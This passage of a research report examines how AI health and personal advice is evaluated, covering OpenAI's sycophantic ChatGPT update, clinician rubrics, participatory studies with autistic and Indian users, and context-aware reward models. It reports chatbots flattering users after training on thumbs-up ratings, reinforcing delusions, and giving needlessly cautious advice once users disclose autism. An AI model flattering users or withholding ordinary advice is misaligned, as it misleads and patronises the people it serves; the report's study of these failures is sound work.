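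Several *reward signals* score ChatGPT's answers during training. One might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe and another whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

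A new signal can do this even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose a user says that ibuprofen has always worked for them and asks whether to take some now. The careful response is to ask about other health problems first, and the agreeable one is to tell them to go ahead.

| | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total at 80/20 weights | Total at 50/50 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful answer** | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
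| **Agreeable answer** | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

The primary signal always gives the careful answer a higher score. But when that signal's weight falls below 60%, the agreeable answer gets the higher total, so training reinforces it.

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial when tested individually. In some cases, memory made the effects of sycophancy worse. This complicates personal advice, because memory is also one way a chatbot can learn a user's circumstances.

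Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about the change in tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy.

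OpenAI chose the users' positive response over the testers' vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call." The A/B test could not have checked the new signal much, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those clicks will also do well in a test that counts them.

The episode doesn't show that users are unable to recognise sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it could tell from early use and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Clicking on one flattering answer is a different kind of judgment from complaining after two days of flattery. Someone who gets a single "great idea!" has little reason to object, but after the tenth they may doubt the praise.

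OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on the Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as sycophancy or deception, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes mostly concern what happens after training. OpenAI did not say it would stop training on thumbs data, which it still described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

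### Clinicians judge sensitive conversations

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a method that relied much more on professionals, including more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers in conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated the model's replies. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT to follow the guides. The approach resembles HealthBench, which also turns clinicians' judgments into written criteria.

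One argument for using clinicians here is that the most serious cases are too rare to show up in average user ratings. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people. Even if the new version seriously harmed all seven, their ratings would barely change the average, and someone experiencing a delusion might well give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms it.

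In a later test, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without "safety summaries", part of its work on helping ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time. Everyday preferences can help show whether a safety measure annoys most people, but not whether it protects the few people at risk.

Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. Automated tests showed larger improvements, but these were over the previous version of GPT-5, so the two results can't be compared directly. On mental health conversations, for example, compliance with OpenAI's guides rose from 27% to 92%. The automated tests also measured how well the model followed the guides that OpenAI had trained it to follow, so a high score shows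 that the training worked but not that the guides are right.

The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. As with the physicians in Pfohl and colleagues' study, some of that agreement would arise by chance. If half the answers were undesirable, kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54. If only a fifth were, it would be about 0.09 to 0.28. Pairs of clinicians disagreed about roughly one answer in four, which is a lot for a standard used to decide how ChatGPT replies to people in distress.

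Some of this disagreement may come from facts that the clinicians couldn't see. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. OpenAI recommends replying that the model is glad the user enjoys their chats, but that real people can offer things it can't, and that the user deserves connection with others too. This seems sensible for someone withdrawing from friends, but a user who is housebound, or who has just left an abusive partner and knows nobody in a new town, might find it hurtful or useless. OpenAI used user research to help identify where risks arise, but relied on clinicians to judge the replies.

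## Case studies in which affected people take part in evaluation

In *participatory evaluation*, the people affected help decide what to test, which criteria to use, or how to score the answers. One reason to involve them is that they may know things that developers and doctors don't. A housebound user, for example, could have told OpenAI's clinicians how it feels to hear from a chatbot that other people have more to offer. Participants can be wrong about what they know, and a better-informed person can then correct them. Another reason to involve them is that they have to live with the advice, so the decision is partly theirs. They can be outvoted, but it makes little sense to call a vote they hold for this reason a mistake.

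### What a rater's judgment is for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of what raters contribute when developers train a model on their judgments. On the *extension* account, raters apply the designers' view to cases that the designers have no time to judge. The designers' view is the standard, so they can overrule any rater they disagree with. On the *evidence* account, ratings can be evidence of a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or of a community's opinion, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive. On the *authority* account, raters, like a small legislature, have the right to settle a question because of who they are, even if the question has no correct answer.

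The table shows how each account changes the work. Evidence takes up two rows because facts and opinions need different raters.

| What the ratings are | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to merge the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extension of the designers' view** | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer fits company policy? | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| **Evidence about a fact** | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually one verdict |
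| **Evidence about a community's opinion** | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the share of votes on each side |
| **Authority** | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | By a fair rule, with majority vote as a starting point |

Agreement between raters is a sensible check on quality for the top two rows but misleading for the other two, because people in a community really do differ. Coyne reads OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as mostly fitting the extension account. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so it was consistent to favour raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. A developer who advertised public input and then dropped raters for disagreeing with staff would be keeping control while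 appearing to share responsibility.

Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate qualities and deciding what role the raters' judgments should play for each. For example, their judgments about whether a chatbot has the right medication dose serve as evidence about facts, but deciding whether it should take a side in a political controversy requires authority.

A context holder doesn't fit this scheme well. Coyne thinks that a lone rater has no authority, and that a group gets it partly by being a random or representative sample of the public. But a kidney patient who weighs one ibuprofen tablet against an important day at work is deciding about their own body, and doesn't need to represent anyone else to have authority over that decision. That authority covers only their own case, yet a reward model would apply their vote to everyone who types the same question. The same patient has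 no special authority on whether ibuprofen harms kidneys, and may have little evidence to offer. A single thumbs-up combines their judgment about the drug's effects with their judgment about whether the tablet is worth taking.

### Samiksha: health questions from India

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a project that tests health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Affected people took part in nearly every stage. Microsoft Research India ran the project between June and August 2025 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and Karya, which organises paid data work.

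The researchers first interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which had already deployed chatbots. They had hoped to collect sample questions with model answers, but the organisations could spare only a few hours, so the interviews became open conversations. From their notes, they drew up eight topics, such as maternal health and care of older relatives, and a category for everything else.

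The organisations also said that a good answer should start by asking for missing details, because users often leave them out at first. It should use familiar language, reassure people without giving orders, and take the user's family into account. The organisations differed on some points, with one favouring reassurance, even if slightly optimistic, and another wanting complete facts with references.

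Fifteen data workers, five for each of three languages, wrote 810 questions that they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. One came from a woman who had given birth by caesarean six years earlier. Everyone was telling her to have another child, and she asked whether she could have a vaginal birth this time. Another writer had diabetes, didn't feel like taking tablets and asked how to control it without them. Such questions include family pressure and reluctance as well as symptoms, which is rare in medical exam questions.

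Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, answered the questions. Twenty-three data workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" each time and recorded a voice note explaining why. They also compared answers in pairs by personal preference. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, acting as judges, did the same tasks.

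When rating answers one at a time, people and model judges ranked the three models in broadly similar order, with Qwen3 first and Llama last. But they hardly agreed on individual answers. The correlation between human scores and either judge's scores was about 0.13, compared with 0.40 between the two judges. In the paired comparisons, people preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M.

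Hamna and colleagues conclude that model judges can't replace human raters in this setting, because people penalised missing information and subtle factual errors that the judges overlooked. The results support a narrower conclusion, because the judges gave nearly every answer a high score, which left little variation to correlate with the human ratings. Noisy human ratings would also lower the correlation, and the paper doesn't report how well the human raters agreed with each other. It also doesn't include reference answers or ratings by medical experts, so readers can't tell how many of the factual errors people reported were real.

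For accuracy, raters had to say whether, based on general knowledge, the information *seemed* trustworthy and correct, which measures how believable an answer is. Even in this form, they found accuracy hard to judge, and they felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. In Coyne's terms, Hamna and colleagues had recruited people who could give evidence about their community's needs and then asked them for evidence about medicine. They accept that accuracy and safety need a separate rubric for experts.

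Samiksha also left out much of what the organisations had said about missing details. Each test was a single question and answer, so none of the four criteria covered whether the chatbot asked for details. Coordinators taught the data workers to put enough background into their questions. The workers also adapted 260 real questions from a chatbot's logs into each language. These contained less detail and often made little sense outside the original conversation, and the researchers used none of them in the evaluation. The test questions are therefore more complete than the ones people type, and a chatbot that never asks about kidney disease could do well on the test.

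### Writing the criteria, or reporting the outcome

A community can also take part by defining what a good answer is and leaving the scoring to others. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried this with pictures. They held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, eight people from the Indian state of Kerala and nine from Tamil Nadu. Each group discussed two objects from its own culture, such as a guide cane or a Kasavu saree. Participants said which pictures they would show to the public and why, then listed what a good picture must include.

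The researchers turned these comments into a total of 48 yes-or-no criteria for the six objects. A guide cane, for instance, must have white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to write its own rubrics. Its rubric for the saree was much like the community's, but the one for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. The one for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black disc on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone.

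Besides correcting errors, participants said which accurate depictions they preferred. Braille notetakers come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, so a picture of either is accurate. The blind participants preferred the braille keyboard because it better represents a culture of touch and supports their campaign for accessible technology. Even a perfectly informed model could not have made that choice for them. Under Coyne's distinction, the mistake about the display is a matter of evidence, while the choice of keyboard looks more like a matter of authority.

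Some of the community's influence was lost when a model applied the rubrics. GPT-4o's overall verdicts matched a researcher's on 78% to 88% of pictures, depending on the object. But most of the pictures were bad, so a judge that rejected every picture would have matched the researcher at least as often for five of the six objects. GPT-4o could reliably tell whether a cane was white, but it matched the researcher only 39% of the time on whether the braille dots formed a valid pattern. Many of the criteria it applied badly were ones that participants cared about most.

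*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collects users' judgments after the conversation. Its browser extension lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation along with what they wanted from it, how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 26 American students, all context holders, submitted 206 reports, of which 194 were usable.

Students rated the conversations 4.19 on average, yet their notes or ratings showed that 45 of the 194 conversations, about 23%, had failed in some way. One student gave a 4 to a long conversation while noting that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. If a developer treated long conversations as a sign of interest, they would sometimes reward the chatbot for making people repeat themselves.

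The notes are less useful for finding errors that users can't see. Researchers recorded a failure only if the student had signalled one, so the seven factual errors they found are a minimum. Students also seem to have minded more when ChatGPT misread their request than when it got facts wrong. Conversations with misread requests had an average score of 2.80, compared with 3.57 for those with factual errors, though both groups are small.

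Ojewale and colleagues present the pilot as a demonstration of the tool, and it contains little of the advice that matters most to this report. They asked students not to submit sensitive or private conversations. Their counts by topic add up to 194 and include no conversations about health.

The three projects divide the work differently:

| | Who supplied the cases | Who set the criteria | Who judged |
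|---|---|---|---|
| **Samiksha** | Data workers, on topics drawn from the organisations' interviews | Researchers, drawing on the organisations' advice | Data workers and model judges |
| **Community-informed rubrics** | Researchers, some of them from the communities | Workshop participants, with researchers editing | A researcher and a model judge |
| **MonitrLLM** | Students | Each student, for their own task | Students, with researchers classifying the failures |

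### Autistic workers and a job coach

Users and a professional disagreed most sharply in a study of workplace advice, *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024). Eleven autistic adults brought their own workplace communication problems to two chatbots. One ran on GPT-4. The other was really a graduate student, whom a practitioner had briefed on how to support an autistic colleague.

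Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4 and wanted to keep using it. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated it 5.75 for helpfulness, compared with 4.2 for the student, and 6.05 for how well it understood them, compared with 4.75. They liked its numbered steps, quick replies and friendly tone, and the chance to ask anything in private without being judged. Several had been hurt when they asked people instead. One no longer discussed work with her husband because his reactions were so painful, and five of the 11 felt they had nobody to turn to.

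A counsellor who coaches autistic job-seekers then read the conversations. Some of GPT-4's advice matched her own, and she called its suggestion to keep written records of a conflict "great, actually, perfect." But she thought much of it was better suited to users who weren't autistic. Advice to "be approachable" is little help to someone who doesn't know what that involves or finds eye contact hard. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* (2024) gives another example, in which a user wanted to make friends and the chatbot told them to walk up to people and start talking. The counsellor also worried that GPT-4 gave advice as if every conversation would go well. A worker who followed its script for requesting adjustments would have no plan if the supervisor refused.

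Jang and colleagues see this as a conflict over whose view should count. They argue that practitioners tend to help clients meet the expectations of existing workplaces, while the participants wanted support in understanding those workplaces on their own terms. If developers let either practitioners or autistic users define good advice, they give less weight to the other group's view.

That conflict is real, but it doesn't explain most of the counsellor's complaints. She objected that the advice was too conventional for autistic people, and one participant had made the same complaint about advice from other people. Her other main objection was that some of the advice might fail in practice. Neither she nor the participants could know, because nobody tried it at work and reported back. Such a test would still leave questions of values, such as whether keeping a job is worth the strain of forcing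 eye contact every day. The worker has a better claim than a coach to decide those questions, though a coach can describe the likely consequences.

The comparison has other limits. Participants compared GPT-4 with a graduate student, not with the coach. There was only one coach, and she read transcripts of people she hadn't met. Much of the participants' praise was for the manner of the advice, which they could judge immediately.

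The graduate student often asked follow-up questions before advising, while GPT-4 usually guessed the circumstances and answered at once. Four participants distrusted the guesses, but seven were put off by the extra exchanges. The set-up made questions unusually time-consuming, since the student took about three minutes to send each reply to the first six participants and every session lasted at most ten minutes. Even so, users may rate a chatbot lower for asking about their circumstances, which matters for anyone who trains a model on those ratings.

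### When a user says "I am autistic"

Only two of Jang and colleagues' participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of such a disclosure in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* They wrote dilemmas based on 12 stereotypes of autistic people, and each dilemma ended in a choice between two actions. They gave the dilemmas to six models with and without a statement such as "I am autistic", and collected 345,000 answers, including those from checks that the dilemmas reflected the stereotypes.

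Disclosure made the advice more cautious. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended turning down a social invitation 15.5% of the time without the disclosure and 74.4% with it. Averaged over the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. Most of the models also became more likely to advise against going on a date, trying something new or confronting someone. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the exact figures are out of date.

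The researchers showed some of these results to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, and said such advice could do real harm. Another thought the same answer made some sense. A third welcomed the caution because she didn't want anyone to push her into burnout. A fourth said of the cautious advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Wohn and colleagues note that some participants found the caution helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

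These reactions also depended on how the researchers presented the results. When participants saw only a bar chart, many assumed the model's reasoning was prejudiced. Some changed their minds after reading its explanation, which was about the user's comfort. The explanation may have corrected an unfair suspicion or made a stereotype sound considerate. An individual user would see only the explanation, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many answers with and without the disclosure.

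The statement "I am autistic" identifies a user's group but gives little information about their situation, so the model fills in the rest with what is typical of the group. Most participants would still disclose that they are autistic, but several suggested describing particular traits and needs instead, which would give the model more context and leave less for it to infer.

In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who described themselves as autistic. Many used ChatGPT to organise tasks, calm down or work out what non-autistic people meant. The researchers also found risks to users' well-being, including ChatGPT reinforcing delusional thinking.

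### Objections to participation

These groups are small, and people chose to join them. Nine of Jang and colleagues' 11 autistic participants preferred GPT-4. If the participants had been a random sample of autistic workers, that result would be compatible with anything from about 52% to 95% of all autistic workers preferring it. They were recruited through mailing lists and direct contact, so the real uncertainty is greater. Small groups can still find problems. If one autistic worker in ten would notice a particular flaw, a random group of 11 has a 69% chance of including at least one who would. A single blind participant can point out that a visual display makes no sense on a braille notetaker, and anyone can then check this. Case studies can therefore establish that a problem exists and often explain how it arises, but they can't show how common it is or whether a model trained on the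 participants' judgments would give better advice.

A second complaint is that people take part without changing anything, which Sloane and colleagues called "participation-washing" in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). One way to check for it is to ask whether the results would have differed if participants had said the opposite. Some pictures would have received a different verdict if blind participants had approved of striped canes, but Samiksha's four criteria could have stayed the same even if the Indian organisations had said that chatbots should never ask for details. None of these studies reports that a developer changed a model as a result. Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as consultation, since participants did not control the results, and urge researchers to be honest about what participants can expect in return.

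Participants may also end up speaking for people unlike themselves. Samiksha's 15 question-writers were between 19 and 36, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. No elderly person wrote any of the questions about caring for elderly parents. The organisations knew more about poorer and rural users, but their representatives insisted that their impressions could not replace hearing from those users. Johnson and colleagues respond by treating participants as experts on their own experience, not as delegates. But they kept only the criteria on which participants broadly agreed, which they acknowledge can favour the dominant view within a community. Recording the disagreement would avoid that but would make the rubric less tidy.

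The expense of involving affected people is less of an obstacle than it looks for a single project, but more of one for a whole industry. Samiksha's writers earned 10 rupees a question, or about 8,100 rupees (less than $100) in total for 810 questions. Training and checking took much more effort, and the five organisations gave their time unpaid. Expert rubrics like HealthBench's are expensive too. But the image project needed 27 people for six objects, and a company whose model is used worldwide would have thousands of communities to consult. Johnson and colleagues suggest starting with a rubric written by a model, asking a few community members to check it, and holding workshops only where it is badly wrong. That would have saved work on the saree and caught the problems with the braille notetaker rubric. It would help less with personal advice, because two neighbours with the same language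 and customs can differ in their health, including how well their kidneys work.

The hardest objection to having affected people evaluate health advice is that local beliefs can be false. One of Samiksha's writers had heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. A rater who believed this might mark a correct answer as inaccurate, and if most raters believed it, the error would look like a consensus. On Coyne's account, their votes have no authority over a medical fact and are poor evidence about it.

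Evaluators still have reason to include such people. The writer was asking whether the claim about jeans was true, and a useful answer has to address it because friends and relatives will keep repeating it. Local professionals aren't always right either. In another Samiksha question, older women in the family said that a baby should breastfeed immediately after birth, while doctors at the hospital were preventing it. The World Health Organization recommends starting within the first hour, so the women were giving the standard advice. The doctors may have had a medical reason in a particular case, but a rater couldn't tell without knowing about that case.

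## Tested ways of combining local and expert judgment

A rater who knew why the hospital's doctors were delaying breastfeeding could judge their advice much more easily. The most direct way to combine a user's knowledge with an expert's is therefore to write down the user's circumstances and consider them when rating the answer. Researchers have also had the chatbot ask for missing facts, sent each question to the rater best able to answer it, and trained models on patients' priorities while clinicians checked the result.

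### Putting the context into the input

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) score an answer in two steps, first identifying the context and then scoring the answer given that context. Because the reward model receives the context along with the question, it can rank the same two answers differently for different people.

They prove a limit on the total error that shows what each step contributes. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers for a particular person, and Δ̂ the model's estimate of it. If the person's true context is c and the model assumes context ĉ, then

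|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the model's error when it is given the true context. The second is the change in its estimate caused by assuming the wrong context. In the painkiller example, ibuprofen is worth 1 point more than acetaminophen to a healthy user and 101 points less to a kidney patient. If the model's pharmacology is perfect but it assumes a kidney patient has healthy kidneys, the first term is 0 and the second is 102, so more pharmacological knowledge would not reduce the error.

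To train a model for the second step, the researchers needed comparisons whose outcome depends on the context, so they used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples, arranged in pairs. Both examples in a pair have the same request and the same two answers, but different contexts that reverse which answer is better. For example, one request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer about vitamins and history is better for a student writing for a nutrition class, while the one about sales is better for a student preparing for a business competition. Some contexts are short scenarios like these, and others are one-sentence criteria.

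The table shows how often a small reward model picked the right answer before and after training on these examples. The last row uses 1,000 real choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. The site doesn't record people's circumstances, so GPT-4 guessed a context for each choice.

| | Before, no context | Before, with context | After, no context | After, with context |
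|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Written criteria** | 51.0% | 86.7% | 51.1% | 98.5% |
| **Written scenarios** | 51.0% | 74.9% | 51.1% | 96.2% |
| **Real choices, guessed context** | 77.6% | 79.3% | 77.2% | 78.1% |

The model learned to use context that determines which answer is better, but guessed context hardly helped it predict what real people chose. When GPT-4 saw which answer the person had preferred before writing the context, the trained model's accuracy rose to 90.9%. That figure is inflated because the context could reveal the preferred answer, but it still suggests that finding out the context is harder than using it.

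The written examples were also easy, which Pitis and colleagues accepted in order to avoid ambiguous ones. People given 100 examples of each kind agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time. A real medical profile might contain a dozen facts of which only one matters, and a reader would need to know how the drug affects the kidneys to recognize which one.

Models sometimes ignored the context. In one test, the researchers added an instruction to rate bad answers highly, which should have reversed most of the model's choices. On the Chatbot Arena data, the original reward model still agreed with the human choices 64.8% of the time. Training lowered this to 51.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed 39.3% of the time.

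A single user profile can be reused for many questions. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test examples as five invented users would, and the trained model matched 80.3% of these labels with the user's profile and 52.8% without it. When GPT-4 Turbo had inferred the profile from 32 of the user's earlier choices, the trained model matched 76.2%. A chatbot could learn this way that someone likes short answers or distrusts tablets, but it won't learn from past choices about essays and recipes that they have a kidney disease.

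Newer models still overlook facts they have. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested models on financial questions that left out a fact. Models assumed a default, and those that looked up the missing fact did not always use it. When two financial measures were similar, models relied more on the user's wording than on an accurate record.

### Asking for the missing facts

A chatbot could ask the user instead of guessing, but models seldom do so unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often tell that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but rarely request clarification when answering it. Giving them retrieved documents made their answers more accurate but also made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. Connecting a chatbot to a drug database might therefore improve its answers about ibuprofen but make it less likely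 to ask whether the user has kidney problems.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Google researchers built a chatbot that asks users questions, and tested it with people who had health questions of their own. In an early interview study, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for several turns first over one that answered immediately. In the next study, the chatbot placed its questions within or after long answers, and only one of ten people answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider."

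The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation. In the final study, 130 people tried both this chatbot and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The new chatbot's first reply contained a specific question 88% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemini. Participants preferred the new chatbot for helpfulness, relevant questions, tailoring and understanding their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or future use.

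These ratings come from people who know the situation, so they are good evidence that people will tolerate questions and often welcome them. They don't show that the advice improved, because no clinician checked the answers. The two chatbots also had different layouts, so some of the preference may be for the column layout. Abbasian and colleagues' diagnosis cases are better evidence that questions improve accuracy, but the researchers withheld symptoms on purpose.

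Asking users about their preferences can also make them less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the chatbot's reply followed their answers. The other half got a reply straight away, with the open preferences filled in at random. Everyone saw one correct reply and two that each broke a requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

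| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| **Average time reviewing the reply** | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| **Accepted a correct reply unchanged** | 61% | 76% |
| **Accepted a flawed reply unchanged** | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and flawed replies, but no better at telling them apart. The gap between the two acceptance rates stayed about the same, at 22 points without questions and 24 with them.

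Some of that readiness was reasonable. Replies that followed people's preferences gave them less reason to ask for changes, and the share of flawed replies in which people named the error fell only from 38% to 30%, which could be chance. More worryingly, people who answered questions named the error 23% of the time when it was in the part of the decision the chatbot had asked about, compared with 37% when it was in the part it hadn't asked about. People might have the same misplaced confidence in a chatbot that asks about kidney disease and then gives the wrong dose of acetaminophen. Developers who train on users' ratings could then reward the question whether or not the answer is correct.

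A model that has learned what a patient wants must also act on it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) reports a pilot with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded. Each model advised on one cancer case and one heart case, in which the patient stated either no preference or one of 12, such as putting quality of life ahead of length of life. The models rated from 1 to 5 how aggressive their own recommendations were.

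The models acknowledged the patient's preference every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift. That shift is 4 points, so the correct figures are 13% to 27%, in line with the paper's own index. When a preference implied a direction, the ratings moved that way 62.5% to 100% of the time.

It's hard to say whether these shifts were too small. Claude and Gemini started at an average of 2.0, so a patient who wanted gentler treatment could move them by only about 1 point. Some preferences should also have little effect, since a patient with chest discomfort may need the same tests however much they dislike hospitals. The pilot had two cases, one run per condition and no clinician checking the scores, so it is mainly useful as a way to measure the problem. It also gives a reason not to trust a sentence like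 "I've taken your wishes into account," because when Basu told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before advising, its recommendations moved slightly less than they did without that instruction.

### Sending the question to the right rater

Another approach keeps the raters' judgments separate and chooses whom to ask. It needs a measure of how reliable each rater is. Researchers usually add one to the formula that reward models use, which gives the *Boltzmann* rater model:

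P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

U is the true value of an answer, and β is the rater's reliability. A rater with β = 0 picks at random, while one with a very high β almost always picks the better answer. If two answers differ in U by 1 point, raters with β values of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54 pick the better one 59%, 79% and 93% of the time. If the answers differ by 3 points, they pick the better one 75%, 98% and nearly 100% of the time.

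The three reliabilities come from Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), whose "raters" are a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test for COVID-19. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* also shows how to estimate reliability (β) by giving every rater the same comparison. A rater who is right 90% of the time has β proportional to ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has β proportional to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The first is more than five times as reliable on this scale.

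A rater may be reliable on some questions and not on others. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let a rater's reliability, β, vary with the question and trained simulated robots on feedback from four artificial raters, each with a different speciality. Choosing the most reliable rater for each comparison raised the final score from 259 to 890 in a walking task and from 396 to 756 in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The second gain is uncertain because scores varied widely across the five runs.

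Some comparisons fell outside every rater's speciality. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these by pairing similar behaviours. This helped slightly in the walking task, but hurt in the balancing task unless they also favoured comparisons where the reward model's predictions were uncertain. A choice between a safer painkiller and a more convenient one also falls outside any one person's speciality, because the doctor can judge the safety and the user can judge the convenience, but neither can reliably judge the whole choice.

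Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) show in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that asking a less reliable rater can reveal more than asking the most reliable one, because occasional mistakes are a sign that two options are close in value.

Freedman and colleagues also account for what a program gives up by asking for advice. In their main test, a program recommends conferences to a student and can pause to ask one of three simulated professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. One professor answers at random, one is barely better than random and one is almost always right. A program that chose which professor to ask scored higher than one that was given a random professor, which typically failed to find the best conference. In a COVID-19 example, the same method found the best of the simulated vaccines with few tests. A program that never ran a test scored slightly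 higher during the trial but didn't learn which vaccine worked best.

These experiments used artificial raters and small problems, and in those by Daniels-Koch and Freedman and by Barnett and colleagues, the system started with each rater's reliability. A more basic problem for personal advice is that Freedman and colleagues assume all raters value the options the same way and differ only in how often they make mistakes. A doctor who imagines that the kidney patient has healthy kidneys makes the same mistake every time by picking ibuprofen. Even a rater with β = 0, who chooses at random, would pick it only half the time, so no reliability value in the model describes this doctor.

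If the reference comparison assumes healthy kidneys, the doctor will look highly reliable and a kidney patient who correctly rejects ibuprofen will look careless. Freedman and colleagues raise a related concern that estimated reliability could correlate with education or cultural background and lead a system to stop asking some groups. Asking only one person about the painkiller will also fail if only the patient knows about the kidney disease and only the doctor knows that ibuprofen is risky for people who have it.

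### Patients' priorities and clinicians' checks

A developer can also give the two groups different jobs. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed patients to decide what a chatbot should aim for, then had clinicians compare the results.

The researchers surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental disorder in the previous two years: 124 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and 211 people from the recruitment platform Prolific. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7%, ahead of active listening, trust, autonomy and support for self-motivated change. All five were rated important, scoring between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5. The researchers added safety themselves because they considered it non-negotiable.

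The researchers turned 100 of the completed questionnaires into profiles and had GPT-5 play each person. For 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit, 50 of these simulated patients ranked five answers on each quality. The people surveyed didn't rate any answers used in training. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model for each quality, then trained a small chatbot using a weighted combination of the reward models.

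In the first experiment, the researchers chose weights of 0.5 each for empathy and safety. The survey had determined only that empathy would be the main objective. Another 50 simulated patients compared the resulting chatbots. A chatbot trained on empathy alone won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety. Training on both lowered the empathy figure by 16 points, to 77.6%, and raised the safety figure by about 15 points, to 62.6%.

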